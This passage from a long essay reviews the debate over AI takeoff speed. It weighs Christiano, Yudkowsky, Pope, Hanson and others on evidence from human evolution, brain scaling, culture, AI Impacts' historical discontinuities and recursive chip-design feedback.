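Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. He reasons that evolution can't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants, and that it acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when the group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science or passing on knowledge could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once conditions favored such changes, progress would look explosive. He expects AI developers to make the equivalent changes as soon as they can.

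Yudkowsky agrees that evolution selected for other things, but he says the human case still shows which designs are possible, including some where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, there must be a short route to them, and AI developers could find it too. Christiano can accept all of this. His view requires only that developers notice the early, weak stages of that route and sell what they find there, and evolution had no equivalent incentive.

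*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this dispute into two questions. It gives roughly a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's argument depends on both being true, which has about a 15% chance if they are independent.

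The 30% is low because whole fields can overlook good ideas. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limits. Developers also can't always train a system for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that wider skills would follow, so its training, like evolution, optimised for something other than usefulness. But the question sets too high a bar for Christiano's argument, which doesn't need people to pursue every such change, only to avoid missing a very large one for long.

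### A scaled-up primate brain

If humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having bigger brains, evolution may not have found any new algorithm. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues tested whether the human brain is unusual for its size. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in small samples. The human brain turned out to have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimate for a chimpanzee. They also worked out how the number of neurons grows with brain mass in other animals, and used this to predict the number in a brain as heavy as ours:

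| A 1.5 kg brain built like | Neurons |
|---|---|
| A rodent's | 12 billion |
| A typical primate's | 93 billion |
| A human's (counted) | 86 billion |

By this measure, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the 2021 discussions, reads these counts as evidence that the important innovation was in the brain's hardware and came long before humans. He notes that rodent brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, while in primates the exponent is only 1.1. A rodent brain must therefore become about 40 times heavier to hold ten times as many neurons, but a primate brain only about 13 times.

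Christiano also thinks that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is mostly size. He estimated that if one extends the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain, the result is about 4 standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He didn't show his working, but a rough calculation gives the same answer. Human brains vary in volume by about 10%, and Shulman puts the correlation between volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold difference in size is then about 11 standard deviations:

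ln 3 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 11

11 × 0.35 ≈ 3.9

This comparison extends a relation measured among people, nearly all of them within 3 standard deviations of the average, to a point 11 standard deviations away. Yudkowsky called it blatantly false. He added that most people with an IQ of 40 may have damaged brains, which would make them a poor model of a healthy but smaller brain.

He also asked why evolution took so long if brain size is enough. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, and a large dinosaur could have fed a bigger brain than ours with a much smaller share of its food than we use. Shulman replied that 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly handles fine movement and probably controls the trunk, and that its cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours. He also suggested that intelligence is less useful to animals that graze or lack hands. But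 he conceded that these explanations didn't fully satisfy him.

Yudkowsky was more open than Ajeya Cotra had expected to brain size as an explanation for the step from chimpanzees to humans. She asked what would change if the step was mostly about size. He said that it would be a pretty different world, and that intelligence would be less scary if evolution had simply added more of the same and got predictably more in return. But he also said that his view doesn't require a major new algorithm after the human and chimpanzee lines split. He is most confident that primates had already evolved algorithms that made extra neurons more worthwhile for them than for dinosaurs.

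Cotra then asked why Yudkowsky still expected a major discovery in AI. If evolution's big innovation came long before humans, its counterpart could be the first neural networks or the method that trains them. Researchers already have both, so the rest could be scaling. When she returned to the point, Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer didn't need an unprecedented kind of steel to be the first aeroplane to fly. This is a fair reply to the idea that a jump needs wholly new parts. But it makes human origins much weaker evidence for his view, because ordinary growth might have been enough to get from an ape to a human.

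Explaining human abilities by brain size doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff either. If tripling the size of an ape's brain produced a human, tripling the size of an AI might have a similar effect. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model three times as large needs nine times as much training compute, which takes about 19 months to reach at 4.1-fold growth a year. But developers have already tripled the size of their models many times. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, which is more than four triplings. Many people felt that it was different in kind, but the difference was nowhere near as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Either a tripling matters much more at some sizes than at others, or bigger brains account for only part of what humans achieved.

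### Knowledge that builds up

Our brains have been about their present size for at least 200,000 years, but for most of that time people were few and lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and modern science only a few centuries ago. Most of humanity's effect on the world therefore came long after our brains reached about their present size, which suggests that much of it was due to culture, the knowledge people learn from one another.

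In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups got about 68% right on tests of the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities. On social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees about half that. The children were very young, and having human testers may have made the social tests harder for the chimpanzees. Still, the result fits the idea that humans start with a special advantage in learning from others, which later makes them better at nearly everything.

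The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not very capable without knowledge passed down from earlier generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. The Aboriginal people there lived well, partly on flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate it too, but despite having normal human brains and several months to work the problem out, they apparently left out preparation steps that made it safe.

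Henrich had also published a mathematical model, in 2004, of when such knowledge grows. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of *N* people. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, so a few people do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes by:

change per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

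If α is eight times β, a group needs about 1,670 people to keep its skills, so a group of 1,000 becomes slightly less skilled with every generation. If slightly better learning reduces α to seven times β, about 620 people are enough, and the group of 1,000 starts to improve. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Some archaeologists think changes in climate and food explain the loss better.

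*Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses a similar effect that the animal behaviour researcher Kevin Laland and Hannah Lewis found in how accurately skills are copied. A skill that each learner copies correctly 90% of the time lasts an average of ten steps before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts 20 steps, and at 99% it lasts 100. Small, steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore have made culture suddenly much more valuable.

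Culture explains the human leap without a sudden change in the brain, but both models contain the kind of threshold that worries Yudkowsky. Human abilities could rise smoothly and still produce an explosion once people began to accumulate knowledge faster than they lost it. The important question for AI is whether such a threshold lies ahead.

### Whether AI has already had its leap

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI has no such threshold ahead. In his account, evolution adjusts only the genes that set up a brain, and the brain then does its own learning during one lifetime. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on to the next generation through culture.

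Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.3 billion updates while evolution makes one:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion

Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure is very rough because it treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, but Pope's argument would hold even if the figure were far off. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so the first species to pass on some of its learning was bound to advance much faster than the others.

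AI developers, by contrast, put most of their compute into training one large model directly on text that already contains much of human culture. Pope therefore says that AI has already had its sharp left turn. Developers do start each model from scratch, but they would gain little by recovering the compute they used on earlier ones. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest. Pope also mentions a training method that did use 10 to 40 times as much compute on short-lived inner learning as on the outer process that guided it. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning.

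Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from this because they don't use landmines. Pope argues that the cause of humans' leap ahead is absent in AI, and concludes that people who understand this should not cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that conclusion quite a leap. It argues that the same standard would rule out most comparisons with past cases, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. This objection is right about evolution in general, which may hold other lessons, but it doesn't restore the argument from chimpanzees if Pope is right about the mechanism.

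*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the mechanism and calls Pope's evolutionary history misleading. Pope writes that other animals can pass information to their offspring only through genes, but chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts and fish for termites, and many songbirds learn their songs. If other species had culture for millions of years without taking off, culture alone can't explain why humans did. Something must have made human culture accumulate, such as language, better copying or larger groups. Pope could answer that the amount passed on had to become large enough, as in Henrich's model. But his explanation would then depend on a threshold nobody has measured, which makes it harder to be sure that AI has already crossed its equivalent.

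Byrnes's view of AI mathematics suggests another reply. If LLMs mostly absorb what people have already worked out, training on human text has given AI the products of the human leap but not the ability to produce them without copying people. In that case, an AI that gained this ability could still make a sudden leap of its own.

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, agrees with Pope that AI won't repeat the human leap. He thinks our brains are standard primate brains, scaled up a bit and trained for longer, and that language linked them in a transition that can happen only once. Elsewhere in the essay, he argues that brains are already efficient and leave little room for a sudden improvement. A commenter objected that this argument would also have ruled out humans racing ahead of other animals. Cannell's account of the language transition answers this, but only if no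 second transition of that kind is possible.

AI has some advantages that could produce sudden progress. A person needs years to pass on part of a skill, while a developer can copy a trained model exactly, as many times as the hardware allows. Another of Cannell's readers thought the easiest gains would come from AIs working together, because people can't keep up with all the research in their own field. AI could also improve by keeping more of what it learns. Most of what a model picks up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers save some of it by training later models on past conversations, but nobody knows how much they could gain by saving the rest.

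Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs take over AI research, or if they start to seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. But he expects both to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and he thinks people can study them by experimenting on current systems. His argument is therefore much stronger as a rebuttal to the claim that AI progress must be sudden because human progress was than as a reason to expect that it won't be sudden.

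### How far one case can move a forecast

Christiano points out that there is a limit to how much the human leap can change anyone's mind. Imagine that somebody starts with a 10% belief that general intelligence tends to arrive in jumps, even when people are deliberately trying to build it. The alternative is that it improves smoothly when people aim for it. If evolution might well have produced a leap anyway, for reasons of its own, seeing one is only weak evidence for jumps. The belief can rise at most this far:

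| Chance that evolution would have produced a leap anyway | Highest belief in jumps afterwards |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

Much of the dispute is about which row is right. Christiano's point about selection, Shulman's about brain size and Pope's about culture are all reasons to choose a row near the top, and any one of them would be enough if correct. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of reasoning. He says theories people use to excuse the few facts that contradict them often don't deserve much prior belief. That is a good reason not to choose 80% just because an explanation sounds plausible, but culture and changing selection pressures have enough independent support that 1% also looks much too low.

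Human evolution shows that a modest change to a brain can be followed by an enormous gain in ability, so a sudden jump in AI can't be ruled out. But it is weak evidence of how likely a jump is, because evolution produced this result only once and without engineers, whereas thousands of engineers are looking for such changes in AI and selling what they find. A missing ability may also hold AI back less than it held back chimpanzees. An animal has to survive with the abilities it has, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an incomplete system can be useful years before it is general.

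## Ordinary technology as a guide, and how to choose a comparison

Unlike human evolution, the history of technology offers many cases to compare with AI. Anyone who predicts a large jump in AI needs a reason to think AI is unusual if past technologies rarely made such jumps, but not if they often did.

### The largest jumps on record

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts researchers collected advances that might have been sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They searched online, drew on their own knowledge and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each advance, they chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and compiled its history. They called a jump robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

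They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. Of these, 39 were worth at least a hundred years, and 14 of the 39 were also robust. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several records at once:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
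| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
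| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some of these achieved little beyond setting a record. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

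Nuclear weapons are a more worrying precedent. Over a thousand years, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests four reasons. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, the United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars, scientists understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and a chain reaction requires a critical mass. Even in this case, AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

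Thresholds also explain why the top speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped with aeroplanes and again with missiles. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect transatlantic speeds until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace notes that anyone following rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump, because a missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across.

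AI Impacts also sorted its trends by how closely they reflected what people wanted. Of 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Only two of the six trends in how well products did their job had one, and none of those jumps reached a hundred years. This supports Christiano's decision to claim continuity only for measures that people are trying to improve. Since 15 of the 38 trends contained a hundred-year jump, there is only about a 5% chance that six trends picked at random would all lack one. However, this comparison rests on only six trends and a loose sorting.

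Neither of the two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and accuracy in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, had a ten-year jump.

### From ten jumps to a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. This one depends on what counts as a jump:

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Trends with at least one robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 53% | 42% |
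| At least 100 years | 39% | 32% |

Raising the threshold tenfold lowers the share by only about a quarter, partly because improvements are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Where progress had been very slow, almost any real improvement equaled centuries of it.

The choice of cases matters more. AI Impacts looked for trends where it expected jumps, so it treats its percentages as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He thought 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which leaves four, or 8%. The assumption seems reasonable, since AI Impacts had investigated eight of his technologies and found such jumps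 in three. But Sempere decided for himself what counted as big, mostly after reading each technology's Wikipedia entry.

The 8% is the chance that a technology makes such a jump at some point in its history, which may last for centuries. People who argue about AI want to know whether it will pass human ability during one. AI Impacts offers three rates for large, robust jumps:

- about 0.1% per trend per year
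- 1.4% of new data points
- 14% of all the progress in a trend, on average

These can give wildly different answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 13 record-setting models in the 21 months to June 2026. The yearly rate implies a 0.2% chance of a hundred-year jump in that time, while the rate per data point implies 17%. The share of progress fits the question best. AI has to cover some distance to reach human level, and a large jump covers so much ground that it passes more milestones than its rarity suggests. In trends with at least one large, robust jump, such jumps supplied 38% of the progress. Combining this with Sempere's 8% gives a rough base rate for passing human level in the middle of one:

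8% × 38% ≈ 3%

Without Sempere's correction, it would be 14%.

But ten years, let alone a hundred, is a very long time in AI. At the recent rate, ten years of progress on the Epoch index would be 140 points, over three times the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project that spends $1 trillion on a language model when the largest known projects cost $100 million. By the commenter's estimate, even that project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power, which is too little for AI Impacts to count. The 3% therefore doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who gave about a 10% chance of a jump of at least two years' progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research.

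### What follows for AGI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AGI is a special case and finds none convincing enough to raise the chance of a large jump above an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It discounts the argument that intelligence might be one simple algorithm, on the grounds that people have invented many simple things before and jumps are still rare. It still treats the question as open. But the review was written before the group's full count of jumps, when it had verified only about five. After the full count, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

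The count also leaves out measures that start at zero. The first scooter raised the number of scooters from zero to one, which was infinitely many years of progress, but every new thing makes this jump once and it is usually insignificant. AGI might be an exception if the first one can do something very important that no earlier machine could. AI Impacts answers that an important novelty should also raise some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that new technologies rarely make those measures jump.

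In the 2021 discussions, Carl Shulman used the historical record to argue that ideas are not very lumpy, because when thousands or millions of people contribute, the many small advances mostly average out. He expects progress to accelerate wildly once AI improves its own software and hardware, so he doesn't need a great discovery to explain a fast takeoff. He called a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment a "separate, additional miracle" and said that a forecast that includes one deserves much less confidence. He allowed that a milestone is more likely than an ordinary moment to fall in an unusually easy stretch of progress, for the same reason that 14% is so much larger than 0.1%.

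The size of the penalty should depend on whether the two events have separate causes. If somebody gives the acceleration a 50% chance and an unrelated leap a 3% chance, both together have a 1.5% chance. But on Yudkowsky's account, a new algorithm may be what makes AI good enough at research to start the acceleration. The leap would still be improbable, but there would be no further penalty for it coinciding with the acceleration.

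### Whether bridges have anything to do with it

Rob Bensinger doubted that the record of past technologies was relevant at all. He saw no reason why the history of ships or bridges should depend on whether there is a powerful new algorithm to be found. He said that if an alien had told someone in 1800 that new physics would allow one bomb to destroy a city, even shaky physics would have been a better guide to the bomb's power than the sizes of boats. Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and compared the method to someone near the dawn of humanity using how high various species fly to estimate whether any species will ever leave the atmosphere.

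Ajeya Cotra replied that the study doesn't depend on bridges resembling minds. As she understood it, the study measures how often somebody finds an idea that greatly improves a technology when many people are already putting resources into improving it, so bridges and AI need to have only that effort in common. Her reply fits some of the cases much better than others. It fits less well for the *Great Eastern*, which owed its size largely to the ambition of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, and for the altitude record, since few people were competing to fire projectiles 25 miles into the air.

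Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussions, treated the record as a starting point. If a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, keeps a fake skeleton at home, the chance that it's true is low because almost nobody does. The chance rises if Alice loves Halloween, and rises a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. Shah started at about 5% for a jump in AI and had not yet learned anything that would move him far from that. New physics would have been a good reason to expect a jump in explosives, but he saw no equivalent in AI, since a brain did not seem to him a different kind of thing from a neural network. Bensinger thought humans were the equivalent. To him, applying the record of all technologies to something like a new human was like walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

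Steven Byrnes questions another part of the argument, the assumption that a crowd of researchers finds good ideas promptly. Besides suitcase wheels and Bitcoin, his counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where players tend to hit the ball, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that scientists were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

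These examples show that simple ideas can arrive late, but a jump also requires the idea to have a large effect at once. Wheels made suitcases somewhat easier to move. Bitcoin was worth almost nothing in its first year, and people had plenty of time to watch its price rise. The chain reaction had an enormous effect, but it wasn't very late, because Fermi's team built the first reactor only four years after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Byrnes needs an idea as neglected as suitcase wheels and as powerful as fission, and AI Impacts' list contains no clear case of one.

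### Growth eras and normal technology

Robin Hanson compares AI to changes in the growth of the whole economy. He divides human history into foraging, farming and industry, and thinks growth was steady within each era. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 225,000 years under foraging. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, says that world output has recently doubled about every 15 years, about sixty times faster than under farming, which implies a doubling time of about 900 years for farmers. If the next era speeds growth up by as much as one of the last two changes did, the economy will double in:

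15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months, or

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, Hanson says that each acceleration took less than one doubling time of the era before it. The next one should then take less than 15 years. That would be extremely sudden by economic standards, but the whole world economy would speed up, so it gives no reason to expect one AI to leap ahead of the rest.

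Hanson has only two past changes to work with, and the data are poor. A researcher who had fitted an elaborate model to the same history conceded, in a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that with data this bad, mathematics may add little to verbal debate. Growth may also have accelerated continuously, with no separate eras. The *Great Eastern* is ambiguous in the same way, since its 400-year lead falls to 11 or 13 years if one assumes that ship sizes were already growing at an accelerating rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight such history deserves, and whether to use the long acceleration or the stagnation of recent decades.

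The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and restated their argument later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In their account, developers find new methods and build products, then people learn to use the products and organisations change how they work. Each stage can move only so fast. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent and expects AI to transform the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and their work.

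This comparison is about AI's effects and is little help in predicting whether its abilities will jump. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the effects will be gradual even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound because many technologies started slowly and later had very different effects. The electricity comparison also works only while AI needs people to adopt it, which is the assumption Yudkowsky rejects.

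### Reference class tennis

By now there are at least four comparisons, and each leads to a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many groups, or reference classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one we pick. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people who stay in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he can't decide whether to go from those two figures alone.

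Data on English people with tuberculosis would solve his problem, but nobody has data on AGIs, so people can keep proposing new comparisons. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and associates it with Hanson. One side asks why intelligence should behave differently from bridges, the other cites chimpanzees, and neither has a rule for deciding which comparison is better.

Yudkowsky also offered comparisons of his own. He told Christiano that Steve Jobs had been unable to find a successor 90% as good as himself, despite Apple's money and billions of people to choose from, and asked why AI projects should have closer rivals than Jobs did. Christiano answered that he expects a technology's progress to resemble its past progress, which has nothing to do with how much people differ. Yudkowsky said that natural selection, humans and AGI form an obvious set, and Christiano asked why it didn't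 include modern AI and *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the set's members are too few and too different for proper statistics.

### Three tests for a comparison

Some comparisons are still better than others. A useful one should have causes in common with the case in question, and people or nature should have been selecting for a similar thing about as hard. The person making the comparison should also have chosen it before knowing whether it contained a jump. Human evolution and past technology do well on different tests:

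| Test | Human evolution | Past technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Partly: it produced a general intelligence | Partly: engineers and investors produced them |
| Shared selection pressure | Weak | Strong for performance, weak for mere size |
| Choice made before seeing the answer | No | No for AI Impacts, mostly yes for Sempere |

Evolution is a useful comparison because it produced intelligence, which AI developers are also trying to produce. If intelligence has a threshold, the history of brains might reveal it in a way that the history of bridges can't. But natural selection didn't optimize for science or technology, and culture may explain much of the leap in human abilities.

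The human case does worst on the last test. People cite the chimpanzee–human comparison because they already know how it turned out. A fair sample would include every lineage whose brain tripled in size, and most of those lineages never built anything. A more awkward bias is that only a species that had made such a leap could discuss it, so anyone who looks back at their own origins will find one, however rare these leaps are.

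Past technology passes the test for selection pressure if one excludes records that few people were competing for. It does less well on the test for shared causes, because most machines do one thing and none of those in AI Impacts' study could improve its own design. Chess programs and image recognition are closer to AGI, and their progress was smooth, but they are only two trends. Whether they share AGI's causes also depends on whether AGI will be a more advanced version of current AI. People who expect a new paradigm can reject AI's own history as a comparison, as they do the history of bridges, on the grounds that AGI will have different causes.

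### Mixing two comparisons

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one class and discard the other. Let *w* be the weight on evolution, meaning the chance that AI resembles it in whatever way matters for jumps. Then:

chance of a jump = *w* × (chance if AI is like evolution) + (1 − *w*) × (chance if AI is like other technology)

Suppose somebody thinks that AI would have a 60% chance of passing human level in a large jump if it resembled human evolution. The 60% is invented, but the rates for technology are the two base rates worked out above:

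| Weight on evolution | Forecast if technology implies 3% | Forecast if technology implies 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 30% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 55% |

At a weight of 30%, replacing the lower technology rate with one almost five times as high adds only 8 points to the forecast. Raising the weight from 10% to 50% adds 23 points in the middle column. So more research on ships and bridges would do little to bring together the forecasts of two people who disagree about the weight. Given how evolution does on the tests, a weight of 10% to 20% seems easier to defend than 50%, which puts the forecast between 9% and 14% at the lower technology rate. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a core of intelligence could justify a higher weight, but their forecast would then rest mostly on those reasons.

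Writing the weight down also makes explicit the adjustments that people would otherwise make by feel. Sempere rounded his base rate to 10%, then raised it to 30% for AI, and said he wasn't doing this "in a principled way". He would have got the same answer by giving a 40% weight to a comparison that implies a 60% chance and the rest to his base rate, and a critic could then have asked him what the comparison was.

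## Trend extrapolation against reasoning from causes

A forecaster can compare precedents such as brains and ships without knowing anything about how AI works. In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether forecasting this way is a weakness. Hanson preferred measured trends and ideas that economists had already used to explain other things. Yudkowsky preferred to ask what causes a trend, because he expected advanced AI to change those causes.

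### Old ideas and new ones

In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky (2013) later quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things." Anyone can invent a theory, he argued, so people should test new ones on familiar matters before applying them to the distant future. He thought growth economics was the obvious tool for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a system uses what it knows to learn more. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions*, he noted that thousands of researchers had vetted the field's ideas over decades.

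Yudkowsky answered that the past usually fits several theories at once. For example, Moore's law, in the version he uses, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. The doubling could depend on the passing of time, on how much chipmakers invest, or on how much thinking their engineers do. All three grew together for decades, so the record can't show which one matters. The theories give different forecasts only if the three stop growing together, as they would if the engineers began to think faster.

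Hanson could cite a well-known result from psychology, the "outside view". People who plan their Christmas shopping in detail expect to finish much earlier than they do, and they predict more accurately if they just recall when they finished last year. Yudkowsky could cite the Lucas critique, a well-known result in economics that Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation at the time. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the old relation shifted because it had depended on the earlier policy.

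Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to an old model before it counted as untested too. Hanson had adapted a standard growth model to an economy with machine workers, combining the number of workers and their thinking speed into a single measure of labour. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people can't do what the original group could do in a hundred times as long. Hanson replied that vetting is a matter of degree and that confidence should vary with it. He later added that leaving a factor out of a model didn't mean he thought it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said that faster, larger and better-designed minds would all push growth upwards, so a model without them would underestimate it. This is a good argument about the direction of the error, but it doesn't show how large the error is, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only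 vague, qualitative predictions.

In *The Weak Inside View*, he wrote that he would trust causal reasoning over a "surface" extrapolation if it reached a deeper causal level and the evidence was lopsided enough, but he didn't claim that it is always more reliable.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

His main example in 2013 was a laboratory of chip researchers who are themselves computer programs. Human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. The simulated researchers also need 18 months for the first doubling, but then they move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months and the third 4.5:

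| Month | Chip speed with human researchers | Chip speed with researchers on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 27 | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 31.5 | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 33.75 | 3.7 times | 16 times |
| 36 | 4 times | infinite |

If they upgraded continuously instead of after each doubling, they would reach infinity in 26 months.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe chip speeds would become infinite, since chips have physical limits, but he does believe the researchers would beat the old trend by a wide margin. His extreme case is a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. He finds it absurd to suppose that such minds would still take 18 months to design the next chip. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same rate after computers had a billion times the power of a brain.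 Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would be what kept the law going. This answer takes the trend as given and assumes that the minds behind it will be whatever the trend requires.

A small delay is enough to remove the infinity. Suppose that 3.6 of the 18 months are spent building factories, which faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.8, 7.2, 5.4 and so on, but never less than 3.6. Chips end up improving five times as fast as Moore's law predicts, so the extrapolation is still badly wrong.

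The commenter Tim Tyler objected that chip engineers already use computers, so the 18-month figure already includes the feedback. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the argument, uses Tyler as its straw man, but his objection has some force, because the more of the work computers already do, the less would change when the researchers themselves ran on chips. There would still be an effect, since doubling the speed of an engineer's computer shortens her simulations but doesn't speed up her thinking.

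### The crossover argument

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research, but he denies that the speedup will start suddenly. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human help, and expected AI to get "continuously better" at it. If it does, AI's contribution must equal the human contribution before exceeding it, and at that point research goes only about twice as fast as people could manage alone.

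Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles every year:

| Years from crossover | AI's contribution | Total pace | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

After ten years, progress is over 1,000 times the human pace, but the pace never doubles from one year to the next, so anyone who watches it has years of warning.

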